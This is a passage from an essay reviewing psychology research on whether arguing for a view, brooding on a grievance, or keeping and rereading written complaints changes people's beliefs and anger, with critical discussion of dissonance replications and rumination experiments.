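Averaged over the three measures, these effects are 21% of the average effect in seven earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues list. The laboratory effects may be larger partly because researchers pick topics that polarise people and journals prefer large effects. Schwardmann and colleagues know of an exact replication for only one of the seven studies, an experiment on legal bargaining, and it found about half the original effect.

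The gap between debaters on opposite sides combines the shifts of both groups. Using the adjudicators' beliefs as a neutral benchmark, the researchers found that the two sides moved about equally, so the average debater shifted her factual beliefs by only about 3.5 points. That is a small shift for one debate, but the debaters knew that their side had been assigned by chance and so was no evidence of who was right.

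### Why would arguing persuade the arguer?

People may persuade themselves because they search for arguments on one side and then forget that they searched that way. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. If the diarist spends an evening looking for reasons to blame her colleague and finds five, that number reflects how she searched as much as what the colleague did. She might have found five excuses as well, so it would be a mistake to count the reasons as though she had looked equally hard for both.

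Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, 44% of the gap in confidence and 58% of the gap in donations. I would not rely on the last figure, because the gap in donations was tiny.

The method also assumes that lopsided arguments cause the change in belief, but someone whose belief has already changed might find arguments for her side more easily.

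Memory is another possible explanation, because people remember their own arguments much better. But Greenwald describes an experiment in which students read six arguments for American foreign aid and six against, and some had to memorise only one side. Shortly afterwards, those students recalled an average of 3.0 of the arguments they had memorised and 0.3 of the others, yet their opinions did not differ according to which side they had learned. With 18 or 19 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Students who saw arguments for only one side did move towards it, so knowing that a reasonable opposing case existed may have kept the others from moving, even when they could no longer recall that case.

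People may also trust an argument because it is theirs, or because they built it out of things they already find convincing. Greenwald and Albert's experiment cannot tell these apart. A student's own arguments were on average no better than anyone else's, but they may have been better for her, because she picked reasons that appealed to her. (Other researchers have separated the two by showing people their own arguments under someone else's name.)

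Greenwald's explanation was that people who have to argue against their own view stop resisting the other side. In the main experiment of *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), 50 students said which kind of education they preferred and learned which kind they would have to defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten arguments was valid. Greenwald scored these judgments from −10 to +10, according to which side they favoured, and compared students who had started with opposite preferences.

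Among 48 students who expected no essay, the two camps' scores were 5.4 points apart, because each camp mostly accepted the arguments for its own view. The gap was only 1.7 points among those who expected to argue against their own view. These students judged both sides' arguments about equally, so Greenwald called them open-minded. Their final opinions also reflected the side they expected to defend, even though the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay. The debaters' beliefs also shifted before they spoke. Preparing a case seems to be enough to persuade people, so a diarist who composed her accusation in her head and never wrote it down might persuade herself just as well.

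The result for students who expected to defend the view they already held is more worrying for the diarist. Their camps were 8.0 points apart, which suggests that preparing to argue for one's own view makes one less fair to the other side. The difference from students who expected no essay was only close to significant, even on a one-tailed test, so the finding needs a larger study. It is still relevant to the diarist because she was arguing for what she already suspected, while most research on self-persuasion has people argue for what they reject.

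### Dissonance, self-perception and the role of choice

Theories of cognitive dissonance and self-perception explain the change differently, by the fact that the person argued for something she did not believe. In both theories, the content of her arguments hardly matters. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either 1 or 20 dollars to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. The students later rated the task on a scale from −5 to 5. Compared with students who had told nobody anything, those paid 20 dollars rated it 0.4 points higher, and those paid 1 dollar rated it 1.8 points higher. Festinger's explanation was that 20 dollars is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, while someone who lies for 1 dollar feels an uncomfortable inconsistency and gets rid of it by deciding that the task was not so bad.

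Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked people to write a counterattitudinal essay, meaning one in favour of a position the writer does not hold. They told some people that they were free to refuse, and simply instructed the others to write. A person who had no choice can blame the experimenter for the essay, so she should feel less pressure to change her mind. Self-perception leads to the same prediction, because an observer learns little about someone's opinions from an essay she had to write. But if people are persuaded by the arguments they think of, their reason for thinking of them should make little difference.

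The debaters are already hard for both theories to explain, because they knew they had no say in which side they argued. But entering a tournament is voluntary, so a determined defender of dissonance theory could say that they had chosen to argue for whichever side they were given.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction about choice on a far larger scale than any earlier study. The researchers based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect of d = 2.40. Typical effects in social psychology are below 0.5. For the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The researchers fixed the design and main analyses in advance. They excluded some students, mainly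 those who were about to leave their university or had guessed the study's purpose, which left 3,822 in the main analysis.

In nearly all the laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments from students. The experimenter asked one group to write in favour of the rise and reminded them that this was completely up to them. They agreed aloud and signed a form. The experimenter simply told a second group to write the same essay. A third group heard the reminder about choice but wrote about other policies that a committee should look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had already rated it on the same scale at least a week before.

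| Average rating | For the fee rise, free to refuse | For the fee rise, told to begin | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the fee rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. Among those who wrote for the fee rise, the effect of choice on support was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing for the rise did increase support, by d = 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) among students who chose to do so, compared with students who wrote about other policies.

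On average, students who wrote the essays went from strongly opposing higher fees to opposing them slightly less strongly, and none became supporters. About half of this one-point change would probably have happened without the essay, because students who wrote about something else also moved by 0.47 points. Everyone had just read that the university was seriously considering the rise, which may have made it seem more reasonable.

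Earlier researchers often dropped people who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side. Vaidis and colleagues kept these people in the main analysis, because those who refuse tend to have the strongest opinions, and removing them leaves a group whose opinions are easier to change. Excluding them, to match the older studies, gave almost the same results. Choice had an effect of d = 0.015, and writing in favor of the fee rise had an effect of d = 0.31. Results also did not differ significantly between laboratories, so a few careless teams are unlikely to have hidden a real effect of choice.

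### What is left of the dissonance account?

The result counts heavily against the version of dissonance theory most researchers had accepted, in which people change their minds only if they feel responsible for what they wrote. It does not refute Festinger's original idea, in which the inconsistency itself causes the discomfort. Both groups who wrote for the fee rise had acted against their opinions, and they felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the students who wrote about other policies, as Festinger would have expected.

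But among students who chose to write for the fee rise, those who felt more conflicted supported it less. If students changed their minds to escape discomfort, we might expect the opposite. This doesn't rule out discomfort as a cause, because students who hated the idea probably found the essay hardest to write and were also the hardest to persuade. Those who changed their minds may also have felt better as a result, and then remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues measured these feelings only once, after the students had given their opinions, and are cautious about what the ratings show.

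They argue that the discomfort also counts against self-perception, since that theory involves no unpleasant feelings. This does not seem to follow, because a student could dislike writing the essay and still infer her opinion from it. The lack of an effect of choice is the better objection, because people who infer their attitudes from their behaviour should infer less from behaviour that someone else demanded.

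Ordinary self-persuasion fits the results most easily. Students spent a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, found some of them fairly good, and became a little less opposed, whether or not they had agreed to do it. Even so, the study does not show that it mattered who came up with the reasons. The comparison group had written about other policies and had not read anyone's arguments for higher fees. If reading three short paragraphs by another student would have had the same effect, then the students were persuaded by arguments, but not especially by their own. A fourth group of readers would have settled this. (Researchers have since given a version of the essay task to the language model GPT-4o.)

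### The critics and the reply

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answers three published commentaries on the study. The most serious objection came from Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who pointed out that students in the group without a reminder still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case the study compared two groups that both felt they had a choice.

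Sleegers and colleagues concede that the group with little choice felt freer than such groups did in most earlier experiments. They reply that in nine earlier studies such groups felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance. That is a fair point about how people have used the theory, but those studies were small and may have been wrong. A better reply is that one group felt about two points freer than the other on a nine-point scale. If dissonance grows steadily with choice, that gap should have produced at least some difference in opinion. The objection therefore holds only if dissonance reaches full strength at a fairly low level of choice, and dissonance researchers have never agreed that it does.

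Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote for the fee rise, those who felt freer also became more favourable to it. This is more encouraging for the theory. It is also hard to reconcile with the previous objection, because it suggests that the effect of choice is gradual rather than all-or-nothing. But it is only a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues point out that a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when defending them and be less likely to change her mind. The random comparison, which rules out this explanation, showed no effect of choice.

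The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the essays were too long, that an unrelated task at the start made the topic seem less important, and that students blamed the pandemic for their discomfort. Sleegers and colleagues are not persuaded. They argue that if a short unrelated task is enough to remove the effect, the effect should rarely occur in daily life, where people have almost always just been doing something else. They add that if students had blamed the pandemic for their discomfort, that should also have removed the effect of writing the essay.

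The failure is hard to dismiss because the earlier evidence looks weak beside it. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that combined this kind of essay with a manipulation of choice. The average group had fewer than 17 people, and the largest had 70. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, about average for social psychology, a study needs 86 people in each group. None of the earlier studies had been registered in advance. When many small studies test for an effect and journals prefer to publish positive results, a literature can look convincing even if the effect is very small or absent.

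The replication tested one procedure, so it does not settle whether dissonance exists, and Sleegers and colleagues say they did not set out to disprove the theory. But we now need better evidence than these essay experiments to claim that people change their minds *because* they freely chose to write something.

### When does arguing persuade less?

How much people persuade themselves by arguing depends on whom they are trying to convince. Pablo Briñol, Michael McCaslin and Richard Petty reported in 2012 that people arguing for a position they opposed changed their own attitudes more when they tried to convince themselves than when they tried to convince someone else. When people argued for a position they already held, trying to convince someone else had the larger effect on their own attitudes. The researchers' explanation was that people expect to have to work hard to convince themselves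 of something they reject, or to convince someone else of something they already believe, and that the harder they work, the more they persuade themselves.

On this account, the diarist's writing would have a weaker effect on her because she already suspected her colleague and had nobody else to convince. She might persuade herself more by writing a complaint to her manager.

Arguing for the other side also persuades people less when they do it from an opponent's point of view. In three experiments with 2,734 participants, published in 2019, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker asked people to come up with arguments for a view they rejected. Those who first imagined themselves as someone who held that view became less receptive to it than those who simply argued for it. They had produced arguments that appealed to their opponent's values but not to their own. The effect was weaker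 when the imagined opponent shared most of their values.

This is some of the best evidence that people persuade themselves by picking arguments that suit them. All the participants thought up their own arguments, so authorship alone cannot explain why some were more persuaded than others. The evidence also suggests how the diarist might argue herself out of her suspicion. She could ask what she would count as a good excuse if she had forgotten to invite someone, rather than imagine how her colleague would defend himself.

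Finally, people may not bother to persuade themselves on issues they care little about. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, notes that the main theories differ on whether arguing's advantage over listening should be larger for important issues or for unimportant ones. Stefan Bernritter, Iris van Ooijen and Barbara Müller found in 2017 that prompting customers to think of their own reasons for being generous worked better than giving them reasons if they were highly involved with the subject, and about equally well if they weren't. Someone with little interest in a question probably comes up with a few half-hearted reasons and forgets them. The diarist does care about her question, because she has to work with this colleague every day.

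## Does dwelling on a grievance make it worse?

The diarist also spent a week brooding about her colleague. According to one popular theory, this should have helped her. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Brad Bushman traces the theory to Sigmund Freud, who believed that unexpressed anger builds up until it causes psychological symptoms. Some self-help authors still advise angry readers to punch a pillow while picturing the person who upset them.

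The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz predicted that venting anger would strengthen it. In his theory, memory links hostile thoughts, angry feelings and urges to attack, so any one of them tends to set off the others. By this account, someone who punches a pillow while thinking about a colleague is practising being angry with that colleague.

Bushman describes an early test that Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema published in 1998. Students read a story about a professor who treated a student unfairly, and imagined themselves in a similar situation. Some then wrote for 20 minutes about themselves and their feelings, on topics such as why they think the way they do. Others wrote about things like the layout of the local post office. The students who wrote about themselves reported being angrier.

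The topics did not mention the professor, and judges had rated both sets as emotionally neutral. So these students were thinking about themselves while angry, which is not quite the same as going over a grievance. The unfair treatment was also imaginary.

In Bushman's experiment, 600 students each wrote a paragraph about abortion and got it back with terrible ratings and a handwritten note calling it one of the worst essays the reader had ever seen. They were told the reader was another student, but the reader did not exist. A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic and looking at a photograph they were told was of that person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a photograph of someone exercising. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All the students rated their anger on 15 adjectives and played a reaction-time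 game in which they thought they could blast the critic with noise.

| Average score | Sat quietly | Punched, thinking about fitness | Punched, thinking about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (15–75) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
| Aggression (loudness and length of noise, standardised) | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The students who thought about their critic were angrier than both other groups, and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. This is evidence against Freud's theory. For diarists, it is more useful to compare the two groups who punched, because they differed only in what they thought about and looked at. The difference in anger between these two groups was d = 0.22, and the difference in aggression was not statistically significant. Physical effort can't explain the extra anger, since the students who thought about their critic hit the bag fewer times.

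None of the groups was very angry. A score of 30 on 15 adjectives is an average of 2 out of 5, and the form labelled a 2 "a little". The students who sat quietly may also have been brooding, because nobody gave them anything else to think about. If so, the difference between brooding and not brooding is larger than the experiment found.

Bushman didn't measure anger before the punching, so we cannot tell whether thinking about the critic made students angrier or just stopped them from calming down. Anger usually fades within 10 to 15 minutes if people do nothing to keep it going. Later experiments leave the same ambiguity. A 2023 paper on the *effects of abstract versus concrete rumination about anger on affect* summarizes them as showing that rumination increases or maintains anger, compared with distraction or with reinterpreting the event. Either way, the diarist would be angrier at the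 end of the week than if she had let the matter drop.

### Taking it out on someone else

People often cannot retaliate against the person who wronged them, and may take their anger out on someone else who annoys them slightly. Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (2005). In each, they insulted students and had some dwell on the insult. A different person then mildly annoyed half of the students, and all of the students were given a chance to harm that person.

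In the first experiment, with 42 students, the annoying person was a research assistant who rushed through quiz questions and mispronounced words. Students could hurt her chances of getting a job by rating her badly. In the second, a supposed partner gave a slightly critical evaluation, and students decided how much very hot sauce the partner had to eat, knowing that the partner hated spicy food. In the third, they chose how loudly and for how long to blast the partner with noise. The table shows how much dwelling on the insult affected aggression, measured as d.

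| How students dwelt on the insult | After a minor annoyance | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about themselves for 25 minutes | 0.92 | not significant |
| Wrote about the experiment and the people in it for 20 minutes | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Kept the criticised essay for 8 hours | 0.48 | 0.16 |

In all three studies, dwelling on the insult made students more aggressive only if someone then annoyed them. A diarist who has brooded all week might therefore seem calm until her flatmate annoys her by leaving dirty dishes in the sink.

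The 20-minute essay is the closest of these tasks to a diary entry, because students wrote down what had happened, what they had felt and what they thought of the people they had met. The comparison group wrote about the layout of the campus. Among students whom nobody had insulted, writing about the experiment had almost no effect on aggression, even after the annoying evaluation (d = 0.04). So writing about one's feelings seems to be harmful only when there is a grievance to write about.

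The first experiment is harder to interpret. It used the same kind of neutral topics as Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema. Students who wrote about themselves felt worse, but they did not report thinking more than the others about the task on which the experimenter had insulted them, so they apparently did not dwell more on the insult.

In the third experiment, the researchers told one group of students to take their essay and its bad evaluation away, think about them during the day, and plan how to justify themselves to a partner that evening. They told the other group to tear up both papers and put them in the bin. When the students later wrote about their day, those who had kept the papers devoted 69% of their words to the evaluation, and even those who had torn them up devoted 41%. But the groups differed in more than whether they kept the papers. The first group also had to think about them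 and prepare a case, and people who prepare a case tend to persuade themselves. Other researchers have tested whether throwing away a written grievance lowers anger by itself.

The three successful experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. The key test in each was whether dwelling on the insult mattered more when there was also an annoyance, and the reported statistics imply p-values of about 0.040, 0.043 and 0.041. If the effects were large and the experiments big enough to detect them reliably, at least one of these values would probably have been much lower. The hot-sauce experiment is the strongest, because the difference among students who were both insulted and annoyed had a p-value of about 0.002. But the researchers left out the most aggressive students, the roughly 10% who poured the most sauce, though these students were spread fairly evenly across the groups.

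### Thinking about someone one dislikes

Someone who dwells on a grievance may also come to think less of the person who caused it. Gladding (2008), in *Structure on Attitude Polarization*, describes a 1973 experiment by Orrin Sadler and Abraham Tesser in which students heard a recording of a partner who either complimented or criticised them. Some then thought about the partner, while others did something distracting. Those who thought about the critical partner disliked him more than distracted students did, and those who thought about the complimentary partner liked him more.

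The students also listed their thoughts about the partner. Tesser and Cowan (1975) report in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* that those who had time to think listed more thoughts that fitted their first impression, but no fewer that went against it. So they had thought of more points against the critic without forgetting the points in his favor.

In Tesser and Cowan's own experiment, 64 students rated how much they liked fictitious people, each described by four or eight adjectives, on a scale from −7 to 7. The researchers then picked four people whom a student had moderately liked or disliked. The student spent 90 seconds either thinking about each one or answering general-knowledge questions, then rated the person again. Students' opinions became more extreme 52% of the time after thinking and 39% after the questions.

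This difference appeared only for people described by four adjectives. When rating them, students who had been thinking moved about half a point further in the direction they already leaned, while distracted students moved about a third of a point back. For people described by eight adjectives, thinking made no difference. The students gave ratings both before and after, so we can see that thinking made opinions more extreme and did not merely keep them from fading.

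Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people fill in what they don't know with whatever fits their first impression, and a short description leaves more to fill in. This would be bad for the diarist, who knows only about a missed invitation and can imagine the rest. But the evidence is indirect. When these students listed their thoughts, those who had been thinking about the person listed no more thoughts that fit their first impression than the distracted students did. Tesser and Cowan suspect that making the list gave the distracted students time to catch up.

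The diarist also has to keep working with her colleague. According to cognitive dissonance theory, this might help, because depending on someone you dislike is uncomfortable, and she could relieve the discomfort by disliking her colleague less. *Dependence and thought as determinants of interpersonal hostility* (Tesser and Johnson, 1974) tested this against the prediction that people who depend on someone think about them more, and so dislike them more. Neither prediction fitted the results completely, but the second fitted better.

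### Does the brooding come first?

Outside the laboratory, people who ruminate more tend to be angrier, but their anger could be causing the rumination. Michael McCullough, Giacomo Bono and Lindsey Root addressed this in three studies published in 2007, in which people who had recently been hurt by someone repeatedly reported how much they ruminated and how far they had forgiven that person. The researchers compared each person's reports with that person's own reports at other times, so the results could not simply reflect a difference between forgiving and unforgiving people.

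When people ruminated more than usual, they were less forgiving than usual. This seemed to be because they were angrier with the offender, while fear of the offender did not explain it. In the third study, the researchers found fairly consistent evidence that forgiveness fell after rumination rose, and less consistent evidence that rumination fell after forgiveness rose.

Other studies suggest that people who anger easily may ruminate more, and that the rumination may then keep them angry. *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination Sequentially Mediate the Association* cites a study in which undergraduates' general tendency to get angry predicted how much they ruminated six months later. *Self‐regulatory control processes in youths* found that male adolescents who ruminated more in the morning were angrier in the afternoon.

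Even if rumination comes before anger, it may not be the cause. The diarist might brood on Tuesday morning because she is dreading a meeting with her colleague, and be angry that afternoon because the meeting went badly. She would have been angry even if she had spent the morning doing a crossword. The experiments use artificial insults, but they avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who ruminates.

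### From a memory to an outburst

The most detailed account of angry rumination is the "multiple systems model" that the psychologist Thomas Denson set out in 2013. *Longitudinal associations between cybervictimization, anger rumination, and cyberaggression* explains that the model covers thoughts, the brain and body, feelings, self-control and behaviour. Suppose the diarist remembers the missing invitation while she is washing up. She gets angry again, and her heart beats faster. Being angry makes it easier for her to remember other slights, such as a joke at her expense in March, which she begins to see as part of a pattern. Each new memory gives her more to be angry about. Trying to control her feelings and put the matter out of her mind takes effort, and leaves her less able to stop herself when her flatmate says something irritating.

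The effect of recall on anger is the best-tested part of this account. There is also some evidence on the body. Pedersen, Denson and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of rumination on aggressive thoughts, feelings, arousal, and behaviour*, compared people who thought about a provocation with people who were distracted, and found higher systolic blood pressure in those who thought about it. (An AI agent that rereads a complaint in its notes has no pulse, so a similar loop would have to run entirely through text.)

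The hot-sauce experiment provides some evidence that people in an angry mood interpret events more harshly. Among students who had been insulted and had dwelt on it, those who found the partner's mild criticism harsher and more upsetting also poured more sauce. The other groups showed no clear link. But the experimenters did not control how harsh the criticism seemed to each student, so something else might explain why some students were both more offended and more aggressive. Half of them also gave their opinion of the criticism only after pouring the sauce, when they may have wanted to justify what they had done.

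The claim about self-control is the weakest. Denson, Pedersen and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Impulsive Aggression*, had 54 people give a short speech over a video link. A supposed fellow participant told half of them that the speech was juvenile, boring and a waste of time. Three minutes later, the researchers offered everyone 10 Australian cents for each small cup of a vinegar drink they drank. The insulted people drank 7.3 cups on average, and the others drank 11.2. Denson and colleagues conclude that the insulted people had used up some of their self-control in dealing with their anger. But someone who has just been insulted may instead be less willing to drink vinegar for a researcher.

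In a second experiment, with 187 students, those who wrote about a provocation for 20 minutes reported less self-control and were more aggressive than those who wrote about something else. In a third experiment, people who were prone to rumination were more aggressive because they ruminated more after the provocation. Anger did not explain the link, which doesn't fit well with the idea that rumination leads to aggression mainly by making people angrier.

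In a fourth experiment, a sugary drink improved self-control after rumination. Denson and colleagues based this experiment on a then-popular theory that self-control is a limited resource fuelled by glucose. But two large replications, published in 2016 and 2021 and involving 23 and 36 laboratories, tested whether one demanding task makes people worse at the next, as the theory predicts, and found almost no effect. *Perceived academic stress is associated with reactive aggression through anger rumination* also notes that rumination reliably makes people feel angrier, but that its link with their ability to hold back a response varies from task to task. People may well lose their temper more easily after brooding, but we don't know that it is because their self-control has run out.

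### Can people think about a wrong without getting angrier?

Most of these experiments compare rumination with distraction, so the groups differ in both what they think about and how. Thinking about a wrong in any way might therefore make people angry. Rebecca Ray, Frank Wilhelm and James Gross tested this in two studies published in 2008. According to NEJM Clinician, 199 female students recalled a recent event that had made them angry. Some then ruminated about it, while others reappraised it, meaning they kept thinking about it but interpreted it differently. The students who ruminated were angrier, found it harder to stop thinking about the event, and showed more signs of bodily arousal.

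Fabiansson, Denson and colleagues (2012), in *Don't look back in anger*, added a third way of thinking, in which people analysed why the event had happened and why they had felt as they did. Each of 21 students tried all three in a brain scanner. They reported the least anger after reappraisal (finding another way to see the event), more after analysis and the most after angry rumination. The exact order is uncertain with so few people, but the results suggest that even fairly neutral analysis helps less than reappraisal.

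Ethan Kross, Ozlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel argued in 2005 that analysing an event can be harmless if people step back from it first. They had students recall an argument or another event that had made them angry. Half relived it through their own eyes, and the other half pictured it from a distance, as though it were happening to someone else. Within each half, some students focused on what they had felt and others on why. Students who asked why from a distance were the least upset. Asking why did not help those who relived the event, and distance was not enough for those who focused on what they had felt.

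This is called self-distancing, and later research suggests that people can do it while they are still angry. In experiments published in 2012, Dominik Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman had an experimenter snap at students during a difficult task, then asked the students to think about what had just happened. Those who imagined watching it as an outside observer were less angry and had fewer aggressive thoughts than those who relived it, and they were less aggressive in a noise game like the one in Bushman's other studies. A meta-analysis by Tal Moran and Tal Eyal (2022) found that taking a distant perspective reduced emotions by about half a standard deviation on average. The analysis covered many emotions besides anger and several kinds of distance, such as imagining how one will feel in the future.

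In most of these studies, participants report their feelings minutes after being told how to think, so some may say they are less angry because they can guess that stepping back is supposed to help. This is less of a problem with the noise game, because people are less likely to guess what it measures.

Self-distancing also differs from arguing from an opponent's point of view, which backfired in the experiments by Catapano and her colleagues. A diarist can self-distance without imagining that she is her colleague. She pictures two people in an office, one of whom has just found out about a meeting, and asks why that person is so upset.

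It is less clear whether people should think about a wrong in general or specific terms. According to one influential theory, concrete questions, such as what exactly each person said, are better than abstract ones, such as why these things always happen. But the 2023 paper on abstract and concrete rumination cites studies from other areas, and in most of them the two ways of thinking had similar effects on mood. The finding by Kross and colleagues doesn't fully fit the theory either, because their most successful group asked an abstract question, though from a distance.

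### Does it help to write about it?

Keeping a diary about painful events owes its good reputation largely to research on *expressive writing*. The psychologist James Pennebaker developed the usual method in the 1980s. People write for about 15 to 20 minutes a day, on three or four days, about their deepest thoughts and feelings on something that has upset them. A comparison group writes about something neutral, such as their plans for the day.

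In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli published a meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies in which some people were asked to write or talk about their feelings. On average, this helped slightly. The correlation between being asked to do it and doing better afterwards was 0.075, or about d = 0.15. At that size, about 56% of those who did it would be better off than the average person in the comparison group. The outcomes ranged from mood to physical health, and most participants were not writing about a person who had wronged them.

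This average does not rule out harm to some people. In 2013 David Sbarra and colleagues published an experiment with 90 adults who had recently separated from a spouse. Some did standard expressive writing, others wrote about the separation as a story with a beginning, middle and end, and the rest wrote about their everyday activities, without emotion. The researchers also judged how actively each person was searching for meaning in the separation.

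Up to nine months later, the people who had been searching hardest for meaning were more distressed if they had done either kind of expressive writing than if they had written about everyday activities. The searchers who had written about everyday activities were doing better than anyone else. One interpretation is that expressive writing gave people who were already going over the separation another reason to do so. Writing about how they spent their days may also have helped them organise a life on their own, which would make the neutral task a treatment as well as a comparison.

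Each group had about 30 people, and only some of them were searching hard for meaning, so this result needs a larger replication. It should still worry the diarist, because she resembles the people who did worse. She has been asking herself all week why her colleague would do this to her, and an evening of writing about it would keep her asking.

### When thinking helps

In both Bushman and colleagues' hot-sauce experiment and Pennebaker's method, people spend about 20 minutes writing down what happened and how they feel about it. One difference is timing. The students in the hot-sauce experiment wrote within minutes of the insult and met the annoying partner soon afterwards, while most people in expressive writing studies write about older events, and researchers check on them weeks or months later. Writing could therefore make people angrier at first and still do them some good weeks later.

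Whether people come to see the event differently as they write may also matter. In 1997 Pennebaker and colleagues analysed the essays from six writing studies. People whose health improved had tended to use words such as "because" and "realise" more often as the days of writing went on. This is only a correlation, and people who were recovering anyway may have found it easier to make sense of what had happened. But it fits the experiments on reappraisal, where people thinking about the same event were less angry if they reinterpreted it.

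Having to explain a feeling can weaken it. Gladding describes an experiment by Tesser, Leone and Clary on people who were afraid of public speaking. Those who had to examine and explain their fear were less afraid when they gave a short speech than those who had only thought about public speaking. People who try to explain a feeling may notice that they have little reason for it. The diarist might notice this too if she asked herself how she knew that her colleague had left her off the invitation on purpose.

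Having something to check one's thoughts against also helps. In a 1976 experiment that Gladding describes, people thought about paintings they had already judged. Their opinions became more extreme when the paintings were out of the room than when they could still see them. People find it harder to imagine faults that a thing doesn't have when they can look at it.

A diarist can't inspect a colleague as easily as a painting, especially a colleague she now avoids. She can reread her own entry, but how much that helps depends on what she wrote. If she wrote "My colleague is undermining me", she has nothing to compare with the facts and is free to imagine the rest. If she wrote "She left me off the invitation to Tuesday's meeting", rereading it at least reminds her how little she had to go on. This is an inference from people looking at paintings, so it would need a test with diaries.

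## What does keeping and rereading the text add?

Most of the experiments described so far tested writing, arguing or brooding, and very few tested rereading. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims, and nearly all of them changed something else along with rereading.

### Throwing the page away

If keeping a text matters, people who destroy what they wrote should be less affected by it. In *Treating Thoughts as Material Objects Can Increase or Decrease Their Impact*, Briñol, Gascó and colleagues (2013) had people write down what they liked or disliked about their bodies. Some then tore up the page and threw it in the bin, while others kept it and checked it for errors. Those who threw their thoughts away relied on them less in later judgments. This applied to both pleasant and unpleasant thoughts, so a diarist who tore up a generous entry about her colleague might lose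 some of its benefit.

But people who checked the page for errors had to reread it, and people who tore it up did not. The difference could therefore come from keeping the page, rereading it, or tearing it up.

The Human Givens Institute's *Hold that thought! Or trash it* describes another of these experiments, in which the thoughts were in a computer file. People who dragged the file to the trash used their negative thoughts less than people who moved it to a storage disk. Others only imagined doing one or the other, and for them it made no difference. Richard Petty, one of the researchers, stresses this last result in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bothered by Negative, Unwanted Thoughts?*. It is weak evidence that people weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since imagining the trash gives much the same hint as using it. The evidence would be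 stronger if the researchers had shown that doing and imagining had reliably different effects. Finding an effect in one case and none in the other doesn't show that.

*Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* (Kanaya and Kawai, 2024) tested the same idea on a grievance. Students in Japan wrote a short essay on a social problem and got it back with poor marks and the comment "I cannot believe an educated person would think like this". They then spent three minutes writing what they thought about this feedback and why they felt as they did. The experimenters promised that nobody would see the page. Everyone read their page over for 30 seconds, then half of them crumpled it and threw it in a bin, while the other half put it face down in a plastic folder on the desk.

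A second experiment, with new participants, replaced the bin with a shredder and the folder with a clear box, so that discarding and keeping required nearly the same movement. The final analyses covered 50 people in the first experiment and 46 in the second.

| Average anger (1–6) | Before the insult | After the insult | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threw the page in the bin | 1.59 | 3.34 | 1.87 |
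| Kept it in a folder | 1.78 | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| Shredded it | 1.57 | 3.14 | 1.98 |
| Kept it in a clear box | 1.64 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, people who got rid of the page ended up almost 0.8 points less angry than people who kept it. The effects, about d = 0.9 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, are very large for such a small act.

The evidence behind them is weaker than it looks. Kanaya and Kawai mainly tested whether the two groups' anger changed differently over the three measurements. Their statistics imply p-values of about 0.049 and 0.035 in the two experiments. They also report Bayes factors of 1.17 and 1.62, so someone who started out thinking it 50% likely that disposal makes a difference would move only to 54% after the first experiment, or to 62% after the second alone. However, this test is not very sensitive, because the groups had no reason to differ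 until the end, and directly comparing their final ratings gave clearer results.

The word "eliminated" in the title is too strong. Kanaya and Kawai use it because anger in the disposal groups was no longer significantly higher than before the insult. It was still 0.3 to 0.4 points higher, and a difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance with about 25 people in a group. The study also had no group that wrote about the insult and then did nothing with the page, so throwing it away may have calmed people, or having it beside them may have slowed the usual fading of anger.

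The students in the previous section who kept a criticised essay all day were more aggressive than those who tore it up, but they had also spent the day preparing to defend themselves. Kanaya and Kawai's participants had nothing to prepare, so their result makes it more plausible that keeping the paper itself matters. It is little evidence about the effect of rereading, because everyone had read the paper over before the groups did different things with it. In the first experiment, nobody looked at it afterwards. In the second, those who kept it looked at their own writing for five more seconds while the others watched the shredder. Those who kept the page also rated their anger moments after putting it away, so the result may not apply to a diarist who leaves her entry in a drawer for a week.

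### Saying the same thing again

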